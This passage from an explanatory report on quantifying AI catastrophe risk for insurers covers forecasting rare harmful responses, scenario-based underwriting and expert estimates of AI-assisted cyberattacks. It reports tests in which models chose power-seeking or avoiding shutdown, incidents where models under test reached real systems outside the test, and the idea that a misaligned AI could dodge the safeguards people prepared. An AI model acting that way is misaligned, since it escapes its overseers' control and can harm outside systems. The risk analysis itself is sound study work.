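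A bell curve fitted to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its estimates were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when no single query reliably produces one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Predictions of this combined risk based on 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

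Jones and colleagues also tried the method on choices that a developer would consider misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for Claude and gave it multiple-choice questions under each. The predicted highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no test instructions had made that choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

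The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to billions in use requires at least six. The Gumbel assumption fixes the shape of the tail in advance, as it did for Venezuelan rainfall. Here, though, it applies to a transformed score, and Jones and colleagues checked it against larger samples.

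A harmful response leads to a loss only if someone wants to use it, finds it more helpful than other sources, completes many further steps and isn't stopped. Suppose a model gives 1,000 dangerous responses a year. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.1% if one in a million of these responses leads to one, and about 10% if one in 10,000 does. Extreme value methods can improve the estimate of how many dangerous responses the model gives, but they don't help estimate the fraction that lead to catastrophe.

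### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models being tested entered real computer systems outside the test. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September, and Meta and Google confirmed others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

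These incidents are well suited to downward counterfactual analysis. An analyst could ask what would have happened if the model had reached a more important system, if nobody had noticed for longer, or if a particular safeguard had been missing. To estimate a probability, the analyst would also have to count milder outcomes.

Estimating the rate of catastrophes from these incidents requires the probability that each would become a catastrophe, which is not available and cannot be inferred from the incidents alone. If each of the four incidents had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, a year with four of them would imply a rate of one catastrophe in 25 years. If the chance was 0.01%, the rate would be one in 2,500 years.

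The count of four is also uncertain. Companies may have missed or not disclosed other cases, and incidents that share one cause are closer to a single event than to four. An insurer would need to know how many tests ran without trouble and whether a model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Once developers fix the cause, last year's rate may no longer apply.

The analysis could still be useful even if it doesn't produce a probability. If most of the imagined disasters depend on the same missing safeguard, developers and insurers know what to check first.

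### Terrorism scenarios that insurers already price

US insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the program, insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016, the Treasury has run a yearly data call in which insurers report on their terrorism business and estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack.

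In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury gives the exact location and the kinds of buildings affected, so each insurer can compare them with its own policies. Insurers work out the total loss and how they, their policyholders and the government would share it. An earlier scenario involving nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

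Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit propose a similar exercise for AI. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond and that the terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in Lloyd's 2023 scenario exercises. An AI catastrophe might spread much further than a terrorist attack on one city, and they accept that the exercise might have to become much larger and quite different.

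The terrorism exercise mainly estimates how much an event would cost, not how likely it is. An insurer needs both estimates to calculate a 250-year loss.

### Combining scenarios with underwriting

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter and colleagues) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has yet imagined. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, where underwriters can try to price it.

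They describe the losses from each kind of risk k with a process that combines gradual change with sudden jumps:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Here α is a steady trend, σw(t) is a random fluctuation, and each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. The number of catastrophes, N, follows a Poisson process with yearly rate λ. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected yearly loss from catastrophes is λξ. The method is meant to estimate λ and ξ, not the gradual part.

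One round works as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, with a sequence of events, the people and machines involved, and the circumstances of each step. It should include at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the loss.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost.
3. The agency also collects estimates for any catastrophes that have really happened in the meantime.
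4. It adds the expected losses from observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then begins another round.

The result is, in effect, an event loss table whose rows come from writers and underwriters instead of a storm simulator. Suppose the table contains a $50 billion event with a yearly probability of 0.2%, a $20 billion event at 0.25% and a $5 billion event at 1%. The yearly chance of losing at least $20 billion is about 0.45%, so the 250-year loss is $20 billion. If the underwriters had halved all three probabilities, the 250-year loss would be $5 billion.

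Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who relies on experience and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. Their first result is that the analyst's estimate of the expected yearly loss falls short by

Σ (1 − π_k) λ_k ξ_k

Two hypothetical risks, a $50 billion loss every 500 years and a $10 billion loss every 100 years, each add $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a π of 0.2 misses 80% of the $200 million total, or $160 million a year.

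The analyst also underestimates the variance of the yearly loss. The shortfall depends on the square of the loss, so rare and very costly events matter more. If the loss from each risk is a fixed amount per event, the $50 billion risk adds five times as much variance as the $10 billion one, although their expected losses are equal.

Third, they find that writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, and when the analyst would otherwise be slow to recognize new risks. They also derive a stopping rule. The agency should continue as long as the benefits of another round exceed its cost, where the benefits are better estimates, ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open.

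These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not show whether underwriters can judge AI risks. The comparison treats the underwriters' own estimates as true and measures the analyst's shortfall against them. The model allows for random errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average to zero, so more rounds will not reveal whether all the underwriters are too optimistic.

The sum also depends on how the agency divides the possibilities into scenarios, because each new kind of catastrophe adds to the total and overlapping scenarios would count the same loss twice. The model requires a finite average loss, but several cyber studies suggest the average may not be finite. It also treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. That would make yearly counts overdispersed,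 like those of European windstorms.

Unlike a hurricane, an attacker or a misaligned AI system could respond to published scenarios. The attacker could learn from them, and the AI system might avoid the actions that people have prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this makes them harder to share and check.

They also consider writers who greatly overstate the likelihood or size of disasters. They propose keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, who can give an implausible story a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters judge such events better than the writers do, and there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to test that against.

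### Multiplying frequency, steps and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from harms that already occur and ask how much AI increases them. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a larger area of risk, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
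3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n × damage per success

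where each p is the chance of completing one step, given success in the step before. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, every attempt has five steps with a 55% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $2 million. About 5% of attempts succeed, and the expected harm is roughly $100 million a year. If AI raises each step's chance to 65%, the harm reaches about $230 million, even with no more attackers or attempts.

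Experts cannot easily say what "better AI" would do to these numbers, so the method ties each question to a specific task. For example, experts estimate how likely a group would be to complete a step if task X were the hardest task its AI could solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss and revise their answers, as the experts did in the study by Hemming and colleagues.

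The cyber study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. The Cybench tasks are puzzles from hacking competitions, and the BountyBench tasks involve real software flaws. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Even one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each person, so these experts covered only the scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates in the roles of five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results.

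The final step is to fit a curve to each estimate and draw random values from one expert's curves at a time, which keeps that expert's optimism or pessimism consistent throughout the calculation. Repeating this for all the experts produces a distribution for the expected harm.

### Results of the cyber study

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the estimates for that date no longer describe current risk.

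The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the simulated specialists' answers was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify another cause, which is that the simulated answers often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline figures. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so the estimated harm can fall even if the best guess stays the same.

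In the ransomware scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated specialists were within 6% of the human experts, on average, on the chance of completing each step. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. When quantities are multiplied, these gaps compound, so if three estimates are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

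Neither group's answers can be checked against a known truth. The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wider ranges when their answers were far from everyone else's, as might be expected, but for others the width of the range was almost unrelated to that distance. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of it.

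A small check in the methodology paper is more encouraging. The researchers altered three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. But the check involved only one reviewer and familiar kinds of attack, which are easier to judge than attacks that do not yet exist.

### Why these distributions do not give a 250-year loss

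The simulation's output distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. If everyone knew that the average was exactly $1 billion a year, the distribution would shrink to a single point, even though the real losses might be zero in 99 years and $100 billion in the hundredth. The value that the distribution exceeds 0.4% of the time is therefore not a 250-year loss.

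Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails, and they recommend modeling the tails separately. According to the cyber study, damage per attack is the quantity most likely to need this. Modelers could estimate that tail from past attacks for ordinary ransomware, but for an attack that disables a country's power grid, they would again have to choose a tail without having seen such an attack.

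The method also needs a baseline above zero. If hobbyists never attack nuclear facilities today, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero, so the experts would have to supply the new rate directly. It also leaves out disasters that no one has thought of, because they have no scenario.

Simplifications in the cyber models could make the estimates too high or too low. The models leave out improvements in defense and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, which could overstate the harm. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, which could understate it, because easier attacks would probably attract more people. If benchmark tests fail to reveal everything an AI model can do, the estimates for every scenario based on those scores will be too low.

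Murray and colleagues expect the method to suit biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. It would be especially hard to apply to loss of control, because that scenario has no version without AI to use as a baseline.

### Catastrophe bonds and broad forecasts

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit report that some writers propose catastrophe bonds for AI. The price of such a bond would partly reflect how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If a bond that loses its full value in a disaster pays 6% a year more than a safe investment, investors break even at a yearly probability of 6%. They normally want extra return for taking the risk, so their estimate of the probability is probably lower. That estimate would still be a judgment, because investors have no more data on AI catastrophes than anyone else.

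Broad forecasts estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without using scenarios. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of about 2%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the period, the two estimates are equivalent to yearly probabilities of about one in 600 and one in 3,600.

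The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so both groups might answer differently now. They were also asked about a disaster far larger than one that would bankrupt an insurer. Their probability for a $50 billion loss could be much higher, but they would need to be asked about it separately.

### Whether numbers help or mislead

AI developers mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities and add safeguards when it passes one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach does not measure risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards reduce it enough. US aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a numerical limit that a regulator can compare with an estimate. Failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

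Numbers also make it easier to find where experts disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold. If they enter their estimates into the same model, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage. Later data can then show that some of their estimates were wrong. A model that predicts ten times more cyber damage should lose credibility if damage stays level.

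Ransomware estimates are useful largely because losses are frequent enough to correct the estimates against outcomes. This isn't possible for the rare events that determine the tail, such as a 250-year loss. Ten more years without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely whether the yearly probability was 0.1% or 0.4%.

A deeper objection is that assigning probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete list for advanced AI, and that their total leaves out any outcome nobody has imagined. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that they have missed little. A 250-year loss of $20 billion would then look like an estimate of the whole risk, though it covers only the scenarios someone had described.

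Supporters point to terrorism, which many people considered uninsurable in late 2001 but insurers now cover across the United States. That market shows insurers can operate with rough estimates. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because the government covers most of the largest losses and the imagined attacks have not happened.

Some uses of a model require less accurate estimates than others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results, though they think comparisons between scenarios can help set priorities. An insurer can also make some decisions using estimated losses without probabilities. If a scenario shows that one cloud failure would cost it $2 billion, it can lower its policy limits or buy reinsurance without first deciding whether the failure is a 100-year or a 1,000-year event. But it still needs the probability to price that cover.
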